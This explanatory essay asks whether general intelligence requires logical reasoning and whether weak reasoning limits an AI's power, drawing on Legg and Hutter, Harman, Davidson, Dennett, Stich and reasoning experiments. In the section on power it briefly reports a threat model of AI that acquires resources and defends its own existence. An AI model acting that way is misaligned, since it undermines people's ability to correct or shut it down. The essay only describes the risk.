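# Does General Intelligence Require Logical Reasoning, and Does Reasoning Ability Limit Power?

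## What the question means: intelligence, logic, reasoning and power

General intelligence is the ability to achieve goals or learn tasks across a wide range of domains. Logical reasoning is drawing conclusions that follow from what one already accepts, and giving up beliefs that conflict. Philosophers of mind, decision theorists and AI researchers disagree about whether general intelligence requires logical reasoning. Some hold that anything able to pursue goals in many domains must reason logically, or at least act as if it did. Others think a system could be very capable and still quite illogical. A second dispute, which depends on the first, is whether weak reasoning limits what a system can achieve, and so whether an AI that reasons badly could become powerful.

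In 2006 a visitor to the website AskPhilosophers asked whether one form of intelligence, such as logic, underlies all the others. The philosopher Mark Sprevak (2006) replied that the question was open and that much depends on how broadly one defines "intelligence". He thought it highly unlikely that logic ultimately explains how well people cope with the difficulties of daily life, but that it very probably explains how well they solve the problems in IQ tests. People use "intelligence" in both senses, so anyone who claims that it requires logic needs to define it first.

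### Measuring intelligence

The best-known formal definition ignores reasoning altogether. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

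- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score, its "universal intelligence".
- $\pi$ is the agent, which for this purpose is just a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment: a game, a puzzle, anything that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
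- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. (A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it.)

The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit needed to describe the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains *universal intelligence* in plain terms as the sum of how well an agent does in all computable environments, with simpler ones counting more.

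The formula measures only how well an agent performs, regardless of how it works internally. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter accept that if such a table did well across a wide range of environments, it would score as highly intelligent, even though it would be absurdly inefficient. They treat "understanding" the same way, arguing that the score already reflects any understanding that improves performance and that they do not need any other kind. Logical reasoning likewise raises the score only if it improves performance.

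A high score on the formula does require doing well in many environments. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, gets a very high reward in one environment and little in the rest, so its universal intelligence is very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations and usually repeats the best one. AIXI ranks highest. It is a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and always picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

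The measure can rank agents differently depending on the programming language used to define complexity. Legg and Hutter expect this effect to be minor for very capable agents but have no elegant solution. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that the weights make an agent's score depend almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. An environment with a short description is not necessarily easy, since a few rules can generate a very hard game. Still, it is difficult to say how much the score rewards long chains of deduction.

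More recently, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defined artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental abilities. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on a century of test results, and gives each 10% of the total score. One of the ten is on-the-spot reasoning, the ability to solve novel problems that habit cannot handle. Within it, deduction counts for 2% of the total, induction 4%, theory of mind (working out what others believe) 2%, and planning and adaptation 1% each.

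Two percent is a small share for something many people regard as the core of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that although tests of on-the-spot reasoning strongly predict people's scores on other mental tests, this correlation need not hold for AI. They therefore weight all ten abilities equally, taking no position on which matter most. They give no separate argument for the 2%, and they concede that other weightings could be reasonable.

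GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% overall and zero for on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5, from 2025, earned the full 2% for deduction but totalled only 57%, partly because it scored zero for storing long-term memories. An AI could fail deduction completely and still score 98% on this scale. It could not reach 100%, because deduction carries 2% of the score, but that doesn't show whether the other abilities depend on deduction. Hendrycks and colleagues do think the abilities rely on one another; advanced mathematics, for instance, needs on-the-spot reasoning as well as mathematical knowledge.

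### Logic and changing one's mind

Deduction draws a conclusion that the premises guarantee, so accepting the premises and rejecting the conclusion is a contradiction. One of the sample puzzles in *A Definition of AGI* goes roughly like this. Last night Mark either went to the gym or visited his teacher Tony. If Mark drove, he did not go to the gym. He would visit Tony only with an appointment, and he had none. Mark therefore did not visit Tony, which means he went to the gym and so did not drive.

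Induction infers a rule from a set of observations, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule is correct. Legg and Hutter give the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone continues with 10, but the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. People choose 10 because they prefer the simpler rule. The formula for universal intelligence includes the same preference through the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so it has a term for induction but no separate term for deduction.

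On one influential view, even deduction is not a kind of reasoning. *Logic and Reasoning* (Harman, 1984) separates logic from reasoning, two subjects that textbooks tend to merge. Logic concerns what follows from what. For example, "p" and "if p then q" together imply "q", without exception. Reasoning is "a procedure for revising one's beliefs", and it can remove beliefs as well as add them. Suppose someone believes p, believes that if p then q, and then notices that q is absurd. The sensible response is to drop either p or the conditional rather than accept q, and logic does not settle which one to drop.

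For example, a visitor believes that today is Monday and that the museum opens on Mondays, but finds a sign on the door that says it is closed. The visitor's two beliefs and the sign cannot all be right. Deciding whether to doubt the calendar, the opening hours or the sign requires evidence about how reliable each one is.

Harman adds that any set of beliefs has endless trivial consequences, and that a finite mind that tried to store them would have room for nothing else. It is also not always right to fix a contradiction. Someone who sees no easy repair and has no time to look for one may do best to live with the contradiction and keep it isolated, which Harman thinks is the proper attitude for most people towards many paradoxes. *Notes on Practical Reasoning* (Harman, 2011) extends the argument to probability theory and decision theory, which are also formal theories and do not settle what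 a person should do on discovering a conflict.

Critics have looked for a principle that connects logic to reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* describes the obvious starting point. True beliefs have only true consequences, and an inconsistent set of beliefs contains at least one falsehood, so anyone who wants accurate beliefs has reason to care about logical consequence and consistency. Harman could agree with this and still doubt that logic has any role in reasoning that physics or chemistry lacks. Yet Harman admitted to feeling that logic must be special somehow, and spent much of the 1984 paper on a theory to that effect, which failed.

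The distinction between logic and reasoning seems secure, since principles linking the two are needed only if they differ. A system can therefore hold contradictory beliefs without reasoning badly. Consistency is also easy to achieve, since someone who believes almost nothing is consistent.

### Consistency, coherence and good bets

Beliefs held outright are logically consistent if they could all be true together. Coherence is the corresponding property for degrees of belief and preferences. Degrees of belief are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, and preferences are coherent if they obey the axioms of expected utility, which forbid, for example, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

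Good reasoning and logical consistency can conflict. An author might be 99% sure of each of the 100 claims in a careful book. If the errors are independent, the author should also be about 63% sure that the book contains at least one mistake ($1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$). These probabilities are coherent. But if the author simply believes every claim, and also believes that at least one is wrong, those beliefs cannot all be true. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as a case where reason arguably requires inconsistency.

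An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game, for example, a player guesses how many heads two fair coins will show and wins a dollar if right. The probability of one head is a half, and the probabilities of no heads and two heads are a quarter each. Guessing "one" therefore earns 50 cents a round on average, and either other guess earns 25 cents. An expected utility calculation works the same way, but uses how much the agent values each outcome instead of a dollar amount.

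The choice most likely to succeed can still turn out badly. In another of Legg and Hutter's games, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. The player wins the note by saying "yes" and loses it by saying "no". By the thirteenth note, any bright player says "yes" every time, unaware that the questioner will shoot the player for a thirteenth "yes". A very dim player who has missed the pattern might say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the intelligent answer, because they take intelligence to mean choosing what is likely to succeed given what one knows.

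Instrumental rationality is choosing effective means to one's goals, whatever those goals are. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for them to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to do nothing. Being rational in this sense doesn't make the goal a good one, and Way notes that if the means to an end would be wicked or crazy, one ought not to take it. Whether better reasoners end up with better goals is a separate dispute about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (one an agent pursues for its own sake).

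### What "intelligence implies logic" could mean

At least three different claims go under this heading.

1. **Logic inside.** The system gets its results by taking logical steps: it holds premises in some form and derives conclusions from them.
2. **Logical behaviour.** Whatever goes on inside, the system's choices and statements obey the rules of logic or of coherence.
3. **Logical skill.** Given a logic problem, the system can solve it.

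The chess program Deep Blue shows how these differ. It won largely by brute-force search, working through possible moves and the replies to them. Each step follows from the rules of the game, so the program contains logic in a thin sense, and its play is orderly enough. But it had no logical skill outside chess. It could not have started on the puzzle about Mark and Tony, or stated an argument for the move it had just made.

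If a table listing the same move for every position replaced the search, the machine would play identically, so its behaviour would be exactly as logical as before. But it would look up each move instead of deriving it. No one could build such a table, but the thought experiment only requires it to be possible in principle. The remaining combination is logical skill without logical behaviour, as in a person who gets full marks in a logic exam, resolves to quit smoking and buys a packet of cigarettes on the way home.

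A system may have "logic inside" without having a written list of rules. People who are told that Ann is at the museum or the concert, and then that she is not at the museum, conclude that she is at the concert. Their inference fits a rule called disjunctive syllogism, even if they have never heard of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a thinker can be sensitive to a logical rule without being able to represent it.

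Evidence for one claim can be poor evidence for another. A high score on a test of logic puzzles shows skill, but is little evidence of whether a model's choices are consistent over a week of work. The argument that inconsistent agents lose money concerns behaviour, so it applies equally to a search program and a lookup table that behave identically. Universal intelligence cannot show whether a system uses logic internally, because the formula gives both the same score.

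### Ceilings, handicaps and power

"Reasoning bounds power" is also ambiguous. It may mean that some achievements are impossible in principle for any system with a given limit on its reasoning, however much time, memory and help it has. Or it may mean that weak reasoning is a handicap in practice, because the same results take longer, use more resources and are less reliable, though a system with enough of something else can sometimes compensate.

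AIXI faces limits both in principle and in practice. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so no computer can run AIXI exactly, however good its hardware. Legg and Hutter add that even if the complexity were computable, working out the expected rewards would be practically infeasible. Practical limits can be just as hard to overcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical statement of arithmetic that follows from the standard axioms but whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. The statement is provable in principle, but nobody will ever prove it, at least not step by step.

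Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its horsepower, but they also describe "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area covers for a weakness in another. For example, developers feed a model enormous amounts of text at once because it cannot form lasting memories. This takes a lot of computation, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. So a weakness that matters little on short tasks may severely limit a model on long ones. Researchers have to check case by case whether weak reasoning follows the same pattern.

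Capability is how well a system performs the tasks it is given, while power is how much it can change the world towards its goals with the resources and access it has. Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion, but a human operator had to move the pieces. A mediocre reasoner with a fortune or an army can do much more. *A Definition of AGI* deals only with capability. Its score is meant to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs, and is not offered as a forecast of how much work AI will take over.

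They also list kinds of AI that could arrive before general intelligence. One could engineer a pandemic pathogen, another could run cyberattacks on power grids, and a third could acquire resources and defend its own existence. If this order is right, a system could do enormous harm while falling well short of an educated adult in many respects, possibly including reasoning.

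## Whether a mind must be mostly logical to have beliefs

An agent that pursues goals seems to need beliefs about how to reach them. The philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett argued that nothing can have beliefs unless its beliefs and actions are mostly consistent with one another. If they are right, any general intelligence that has beliefs must be at least roughly logical.

### The argument from attributing beliefs

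Nobody can see a belief, but people attribute beliefs to each other to make sense of what they say and do. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) described this as a strategy for predicting behaviour. The predictor treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and then predicts that it will act to get what it wants, given its beliefs. People do this so habitually that they barely notice. For example, almost anyone can foresee what would go wrong if each Oxford college could invent and award its own degrees, without knowing anything about the brains of the people involved.

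Dennett predicts a system's behaviour by first assuming that it is perfectly rational, meaning that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. He then revises this assumption downwards as the evidence requires. In his view, a believer is just a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail. That includes a chess computer, which we can predict won't take a knight if it would later lose a rook, and in a modest way even a thermostat.

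Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, a posthumous collection of essays, reached a similar conclusion by asking what makes a belief the belief it is. Combined, their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. We attribute beliefs and desires in order to explain and predict behaviour, including speech.
2. A belief is the belief it is because of its connections to other beliefs, to desires and to action. Someone who believes that it is about to rain, and wants to stay dry, will tend to take an umbrella.
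3. So we can attribute one belief only along with many others that mostly fit with it.
4. If someone's behaviour fits no such pattern, we have no grounds for attributing any particular belief to them.
5. Anything that has beliefs therefore has beliefs that mostly hang together.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about connections between beliefs. Ludwig's survey of the debate, *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, gives the example of someone who believes that there is a gun in the desk drawer. That person must also believe that guns fire bullets and that drawers open and have space inside them. If they denied all of this and still said "there's a gun in the drawer", we would naturally conclude that they meant something else by the words, or nothing.

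In *Mental Events*, Davidson argues that we cannot assign beliefs to people without finding them largely consistent, for much the same reason that we cannot assign lengths to rods whose measurements conflict. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first must be longer than the third. Suppose careful measurements kept showing the third rod to be longer than the first. We could blame the method, decide that the rods were not rigid, or give up the rule. But as long as the result stood, we could not assign the rods any lengths, not even wrong ones. Davidson did not think we are being generous when we treat people as largely consistent, since "too much confusion leaves nothing to be confused about".

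Suppose a man called Tom looks out of the window, says it is about to rain, and leaves without his umbrella. This is easy to explain if he forgot it or doesn't mind getting wet. But Tom then says that he hates getting wet and that he had not forgotten the umbrella. He might have been joking about the rain, but he phones his sister to warn her about it, and then hangs out his washing. When she asks whether the washing will get soaked, he says that of course it will, which is why he is hanging it out to dry. If Tom uses "rain" to mean sunshine, that would explain the washing but not the warning. That explanation also fails the next day, when he tells her that the sunshine has flooded the cellar and that the cellar has never been drier.

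Each repair needs a new assumption, and after a while the assumptions explain nothing. There is as much reason to say that Tom expects rain as that he doesn't, and neither claim helps predict what he will do next. Davidson and Dennett would say that Tom has no definite beliefs about the weather, rather than a great many contradictory ones.

Even so, Tom is mostly rational. He dials his sister's number correctly and knows what clothes pegs are for. A thoroughly illogical Tom would have to lose those abilities too, and it would then be hard to describe him as phoning anyone or hanging anything out. There is no sharp line at which he stops being an agent because, as Ludwig notes, "agent" is a vague word that we become less willing to apply as the incoherence grows.

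The argument allows for plenty of ordinary irrationality. Davidson once walked into the house next door, which had the same layout as his own in mirror image, and thought he was at home. When the neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he thought her exceptionally kind, and he assumed that his own wife had moved the furniture and bought some more. His beliefs were false, but they explained what he saw. If he was irrational, it was because he had broken his own rule of looking for another explanation once his explanations became far-fetched. Davidson held that irrationality is always an inner conflict like this, between some of a person's beliefs or actions and the rest of what that person accepts.

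Someone with such conflicts can even believe something and also believe its opposite, provided that they keep the two beliefs apart. But Davidson thought that nobody can believe a statement of the form "p and not-p" while seeing that it has that form, and that if we think we have met someone who does, we have misunderstood them.

### Cards, bank tellers and suicide notes

From the 1960s on, psychologists found that people make a surprising number of mistakes in simple reasoning. Peter Wason's selection task is the best-known test of deduction. An experimenter shows a participant four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are A, K, 2 and 7. The experimenter then states a rule: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The participant must say which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

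The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 2 is irrelevant, because the rule allows a consonant to have an even number behind it. Stich (1985) reports in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* that only 5 of 128 university students (4%) solved a task of this kind. The most common mistakes were to choose the A and the 2, or the A alone. *The Wason Selection Task*, a meta-analysis of hundreds of experiments, confirms that people tend to overlook a card that could prove the rule false.

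People do much better with some other rules. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine they were police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 21. The right choice is to check the beer drinker's age and the underage customer's drink. The logic is the same as for choosing the A and the 7. According to Nautilus, a science magazine, 75% of the subjects got it right.

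Stich describes another experiment, in which the rule was that a sealed envelope must carry a 5d stamp, and 22 of 24 people solved the task. The subjects were British, and Britain had charged less for unsealed mail. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* recounts that Griggs and Cox could not reproduce the effect with Americans. One explanation is that the British subjects remembered what cheating on postage looks like and did not need to work it out. If so, their success is weak evidence that they had grasped the logic.

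The "Linda" problem tests judgements of probability. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman of 31 who is single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. In one group of 142 students, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description cannot be more probable:

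$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

People make the same mistake in cases other than Linda's. Stich describes an experiment in which Kahneman and Tversky gave people personality sketches and asked how likely each person was to be a lawyer, a Republican or a Republican lawyer. If a man seemed unlikely to be a lawyer but likely to be a Republican, people rated "Republican lawyer" as more likely than "lawyer". Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge how well the sketch resembles each stereotype and then average the two judgments.

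People can also keep a belief after losing their reason for it. Stich recounts a study in which subjects tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told some subjects that they were doing very well and others that they were doing badly, regardless of their answers. Afterwards the experimenters admitted they had made up the scores and showed each subject the instruction sheet that had assigned the score in advance. Subjects given high scores still rated their ability much higher than those given average scores did, and subjects given low scores still rated theirs lower.

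None of these subjects resembles Tom. Each experimenter could say what the subjects believed and what they had got wrong. Ludwig thinks this is the main reason such results do not refute Davidson. An experimenter who says that a student chose the wrong card must assume that the student understood the instructions, wanted to follow them, could tell a vowel from a consonant and meant the choice as an answer. Borrowing a comparison from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, Ludwig adds that concluding from these tests that people are irrational is like concluding that they cannot see because their eyesight falls short of some superhuman standard.

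The comparison works better for the suicide notes than for the cards, because seeing that the 7 matters doesn't take superhuman ability, and people generally accept the answer once someone explains it. Still, the experiments can show that people are bad at particular kinds of reasoning without showing that they are irrational overall.

### Cohen's defence of human reason, and Stich's reply

The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen went further in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), arguing that no experiment could show that people's basic ability to reason is faulty. In Stich's account, Cohen starts from the claim that people's intuitions about particular inferences are the only evidence of which rules of reasoning are correct. A logician collects these intuitions and looks for the simplest set of principles that fits all but a few stray ones.

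Now suppose a psychologist wants to describe ordinary people's reasoning ability. The psychologist must start with the same intuitions as the logician and look for the simplest principles behind them, so both will arrive at the same theory. The way people are able to reason must therefore match the way they ought to reason. If it seemed not to, that would be evidence that the logician had got the rules wrong.

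Cohen accepted that people make mistakes, but he attributed them to performance, not competence. A fluent speaker sometimes loses track of a long sentence and produces bad grammar because of a lapse in memory or attention, but nobody concludes that the speaker doesn't know the language. Similarly, someone who picks the wrong card may have been careless or may have misread the question. Everyday speech gives some support to the misreading explanation. Ludwig imagines a card sharp who says "if it has this mark on the back, it's an ace". Listeners will assume that all the aces have the mark, although that doesn't strictly follow. People who read Wason's rule as working in both directions have a good reason to turn over the 2.

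However, carelessness does not explain every error. In a version of the task that Stich describes, a mask covered half of each card, and the rule was that a card with a circle on the left has a circle on the right. Some subjects said that they needed to unmask only the card with a circle showing on the left. The experimenters then had them unmask the left half of a card with no circle on the right, which revealed a circle. Many agreed that this card proved the rule false but still insisted that they had not needed to unmask it.

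Stich's main objection to Cohen is that people may differ in their competence. French speakers and English speakers have different grammars in their heads, and so, to a lesser extent, do an Oxford don and a Shetland crofter. This causes no trouble in linguistics, because nobody needs to say which grammar is right. But if people also have different reasoning abilities, Cohen's method produces several theories of good reasoning and no way to choose between them. Two possible answers are that each person's own rules are right for that person, or that the majority's rules are right. Stich rejects both, because under either one a plainly bad inference could count as good. For instance, most people seem to ignore regression to the mean (the tendency of an unusually high or low result to be followed by a more ordinary one), but they are still wrong to ignore it.

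Stich proposes that the standard comes from experts, meaning the principles that people skilled in statistics or logic accept after reflection. This fits what happens in practice, since a sensible person who finds regression to the mean baffling will usually defer to a statistician. But the proposal needs a way to identify experts, and defining them as people who reason well would be circular. Cohen has a larger problem, because his view requires everyone to share a single competence. Whether they do is an empirical question, and Stich found only a brief suggestion in Cohen's paper that the competence might be innate.

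Stich also disputes Dennett's second argument, that natural selection would have made us rational because animals with true beliefs outcompete animals with false ones. He gives the example of rats, which avoid a distinctive taste if they fall ill after eating something with it, even if radiation caused the illness and it began up to 12 hours later. In the wild, many rat illnesses probably have nothing to do with food, so most of these "beliefs" may well be false. The habit can still help rats survive, because avoiding harmless food does them little harm and eating poison does them a great deal.

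Selection can also produce a method that works only in some settings. One kind of toad learns after a single attempt not to eat a noxious millipede, but it will keep swallowing small metal pellets rolled past it until it is full. Its way of choosing food works well enough where there are no such pellets. A general intelligence has to cope with many settings, so it can't rely as much as a toad can on methods that happen to suit one of them. This is a reason to expect broad intelligence and good reasoning to go together, but it doesn't show that they must.

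### How much logic the argument secures

Stich thinks Dennett is wrong to start from perfect rationality. He argues that when we attribute beliefs to other people, we assume only that they are like us in the relevant ways. We can easily describe someone who chooses the wrong card because we can imagine doing the same, but we cannot make sense of attributing beliefs to Tom on the second day because we cannot imagine being him. This explains why blatant contradictions make us doubt our interpretation, without implying that ordinary mistakes should.

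Stich acknowledges that he is close to Davidson on this point. Davidson also said that interpreters must start by assuming that the other person is much like themselves, and he denied that there is any definite list of principles that every thinker must obey. If Stich is right, Davidson's conclusion still holds, but in a weaker form than the phrase "mostly rational" suggests.

Having beliefs still requires some logic. Believers must make the simplest inferences that go with their concepts. A person who accepts that the day is cold and wet, but cannot infer that it is cold, does not understand "and". Ludwig uses this point against the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who imagined people who find our easy inferences hard and our hard ones easy. Believers also cannot knowingly accept an open contradiction, and their actions must usually bear some relation to what they want.

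The argument supports little more than this. Someone could meet all of these conditions and still fail the selection task, get the Linda problem wrong, be unable to follow any proof longer than three steps, and hold hundreds of beliefs that conflict in ways nobody has noticed. Most people probably fit much of this description.

Having beliefs is also different from being intelligent. Legg and Hutter's formula measures intelligence by success across many environments, without reference to beliefs. On Stich's account, if a creature were so unlike us that we could make no sense of its beliefs, we would have to stop describing it as having any, but it might still build bridges. Dennett could reply that if a creature reliably gets what it is after in many different situations, we can predict its behaviour by treating it as rational, and that this is all it takes to be a believer. But that would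 only show that the creature's behaviour is logical. A thermostat passes a modest version of his test without deriving anything from premises.

### Do more intelligent people reason more logically?

If intelligence and logic were unrelated, people who do well on intelligence tests should do no better than others on Wason's cards. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues tested this in *General intelligence predicts reasoning ability even for evolutionarily familiar content* (2011) with 112 students aged 16 to 18 at a selective college in Cambridge, England. The students read 14 short stories, each containing a rule, and saw five cards for each story, one at a time. They had four seconds per card to decide whether they needed to turn it over, making 70 decisions per student.

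Some rules were arbitrary, such as "if the soda is diet, then it has to be in a purple container". Others were about avoiding danger (surfers in cold water must wear a wetsuit) or about fair exchange (anyone who borrows the motorcycle must wash it). The researchers estimated each student's general intelligence from six measures, which covered visual patterns, verbal reasoning, mental rotation, learning, working memory and speed. These are the correlations they found between general intelligence and accuracy on the cards, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

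| Type of rule | Correlation with general intelligence |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 0.25 |
| Avoiding danger | 0.36 |
| Fair exchange | 0.44 |
| All three combined | 0.45 |

A correlation of 0.45 means that differences in general intelligence statistically account for about a fifth of the differences in accuracy ($0.45^2 \approx 0.20$). That is a substantial link by the standards of psychology, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Part of the link may arise because two of the six measures are themselves tests of reasoning. But the students were abler than average, and a narrow range of ability tends to weaken correlations.

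Intelligence correlated less strongly with performance on the arbitrary rules than on the fair-exchange rules. The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa had predicted that intelligence would matter most for the arbitrary rules, where experience is no help, because he thought general intelligence evolved to deal with new problems. Kaufman and colleagues think the correlation was probably lower because the arbitrary items measured ability less reliably (0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.73 for fair exchange). Correcting for that raises the correlations to about 0.36 for the arbitrary rules and 0.51 for fair exchange, so unreliable measurement seems to explain only part of the gap. Earlier studies had conflicting results on this question. None of the 14 stories used bare letters and numbers, as Wason's original version did, so the experiment cannot show how intelligence relates to performance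 on that version.

Keith Stanovich, a Canadian psychologist, argues that intelligence tests measure how much mental processing a person can manage. He says thinking rationally also requires noticing that a first impression might be wrong, being willing to stop and check it, and knowing something about probability and evidence. A person can have plenty of processing power and rarely use it to check first impressions.

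In 2008 Stanovich and Richard West reported seven studies in which many well-known biases had essentially no correlation with cognitive ability. These included making the mistake in the Linda problem, being swayed by how a choice is worded, continuing to spend on something because of money already spent, and judging evidence by whether it favours one's own side. In many of these studies each student saw only one version of a problem, so nothing alerted them to a conflict. In a further experiment, students with higher cognitive ability avoided some errors more often, including the usual mistake on Wason's cards. Intelligence seems to help most when it is clear that a problem calls for careful reasoning, and much less when people have to realise this for themselves.

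The positive correlations also bear on the dispute between Cohen and Stich. Kaufman and colleagues endorse Stanovich and West's argument that if the textbook answer to the card problem were the wrong standard, it would be odd for people with greater mental capacity to give that answer more often. The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because able students have usually also had more practice at giving textbook answers.

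### Luria's interviews

In 1931 the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed farmers in Uzbekistan, many of whom had never been to school. *Solving Syllogisms is Not Intelligence* (2025), an essay on the interviews, quotes one of his questions. He told the farmers that every bear in the snowy Far North is white, and that Novaya Zemlya lies in the Far North and has snow all year round. Then he asked what colour the bears there are.

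A man of 37 replied that there are different sorts of bears. When Luria repeated the question, the man said that he had seen a black bear and no others, and that people like him speak only of what they have seen. He added that someone who had been there might be able to answer. When Luria pressed him again, he said that he might believe an old man who had seen a white bear, "but I've never seen one and hence I can't say". A younger man who was listening then said that, going by Luria's words, the bears must be white.

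Luria also showed people pictures of an axe, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which was the odd one out. People who could read almost always removed the log, because the other three are tools. One illiterate man of 25 said they all belonged together, since the saw and the hatchet are for cutting up the log. He said that if he had to remove one, it would be the hatchet, because it does the job less well than the saw.

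Luria thought that schooling and the new collective farms were moving people from reasoning tied to practical experience towards reasoning in abstract categories. The American scholar Walter Ong put more weight on literacy, pointing out that people who had learned to write were more willing to go along with the puzzles. These explanations are hard to separate using the interviews, because people who learn to read usually do so at school, where they also get used to odd questions from strangers.

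A third reading is that the farmers could reason but saw no point in the exercise. *Solving Syllogisms is Not Intelligence* supports this with a 1989 experiment by the psychologist Ruth Byrne. Byrne told her subjects that Amy will stay late at the library if she has an essay due, that she will stay late if the library is open, and that she does have an essay due. It follows logically that Amy will stay late, but 62% of the subjects would not draw that conclusion. Like the farmer, they used what they knew about the world, in this case that libraries close, when the puzzle required them to ignore it.

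The farmer's own words support this third reading. He held that a person cannot speak about something he has not seen, and he had not seen the bears, so he concluded that he could not speak about them. This is a valid deduction from premises he accepted, so his refusal does not show that he lacked logic, and it is no evidence that a person can manage without it. It does show that someone can run a farm without learning to accept a stranger's premises for a puzzle, a habit people need to do well on most tests of logic.

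## How logical a finite agent can be

Having beliefs takes some logic, but nothing with limited time, memory and computing power can be perfectly logical. The standard way of modelling belief leaves out these limits. It represents a state of mind as a set of possible worlds, or ways things might be, and assumes the believer accepts whatever is true in all of them. The believer therefore accepts every logical consequence of their beliefs, which logicians call logical omniscience. For example, anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic would believe all the theorems, because the theorems are true in every world where the axioms are true. *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* (2018) calls this assumption inappropriate for most agents with limited resources, "like humans or robots".

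No finite mind can hold all the consequences of its beliefs, as Harman noted, because there are infinitely many. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, adds that most of them are too long for anyone to state in a lifetime, let alone understand. Better hardware would not remove this limit, since a creature that could use the whole galaxy until the heat death of the universe would still be finite.

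Some logicians have kept the model and added that people are unaware of the consequences they miss. *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience* argues that this explanation fails for Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians spent centuries trying to find out whether the conjecture follows from axioms they accept, so they were aware of it.

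### Checking beliefs for contradictions

An agent might aim only to avoid contradicting itself, instead of trying to believe every consequence of its beliefs, but even that is harder than it sounds. It can test whether its beliefs are consistent with a truth table, which has a line for every combination of true and false among the simple statements that make up the beliefs. The beliefs are consistent if at least one line makes all of them true.

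The museum visitor from earlier believed that it was Monday and that the museum opens on Mondays, and then read on a sign that it was closed. These claims involve two simple statements, "it is Monday" and "the museum is open", so the table has four lines. No line makes both beliefs and the sign true. But any two of the three are compatible, so comparing them in pairs would not reveal the inconsistency.

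Each further statement doubles the table, so $n$ independent statements need $2^n$ lines. This is how long a computer would take to go through them at a billion lines per second:

| Independent statements | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | a thousandth of a second |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 60 | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 37 years |
| 100 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 40 trillion years |
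| 140 | $1.4 \times 10^{42}$ | 44 trillion trillion years |

In 1986 Cherniak made a similar calculation for an imaginary supercomputer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, the machine would need 20 billion years, longer than the universe has existed, to check just 140 independent beliefs. The truth table for 140 beliefs has $2^{140}$ lines, or about $1.4 \times 10^{42}$, so the machine would be checking about two trillion trillion lines per second. (The encyclopedia describes these checks as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs.) A machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more beliefs in the same time, because ten more beliefs multiply the number of lines by $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

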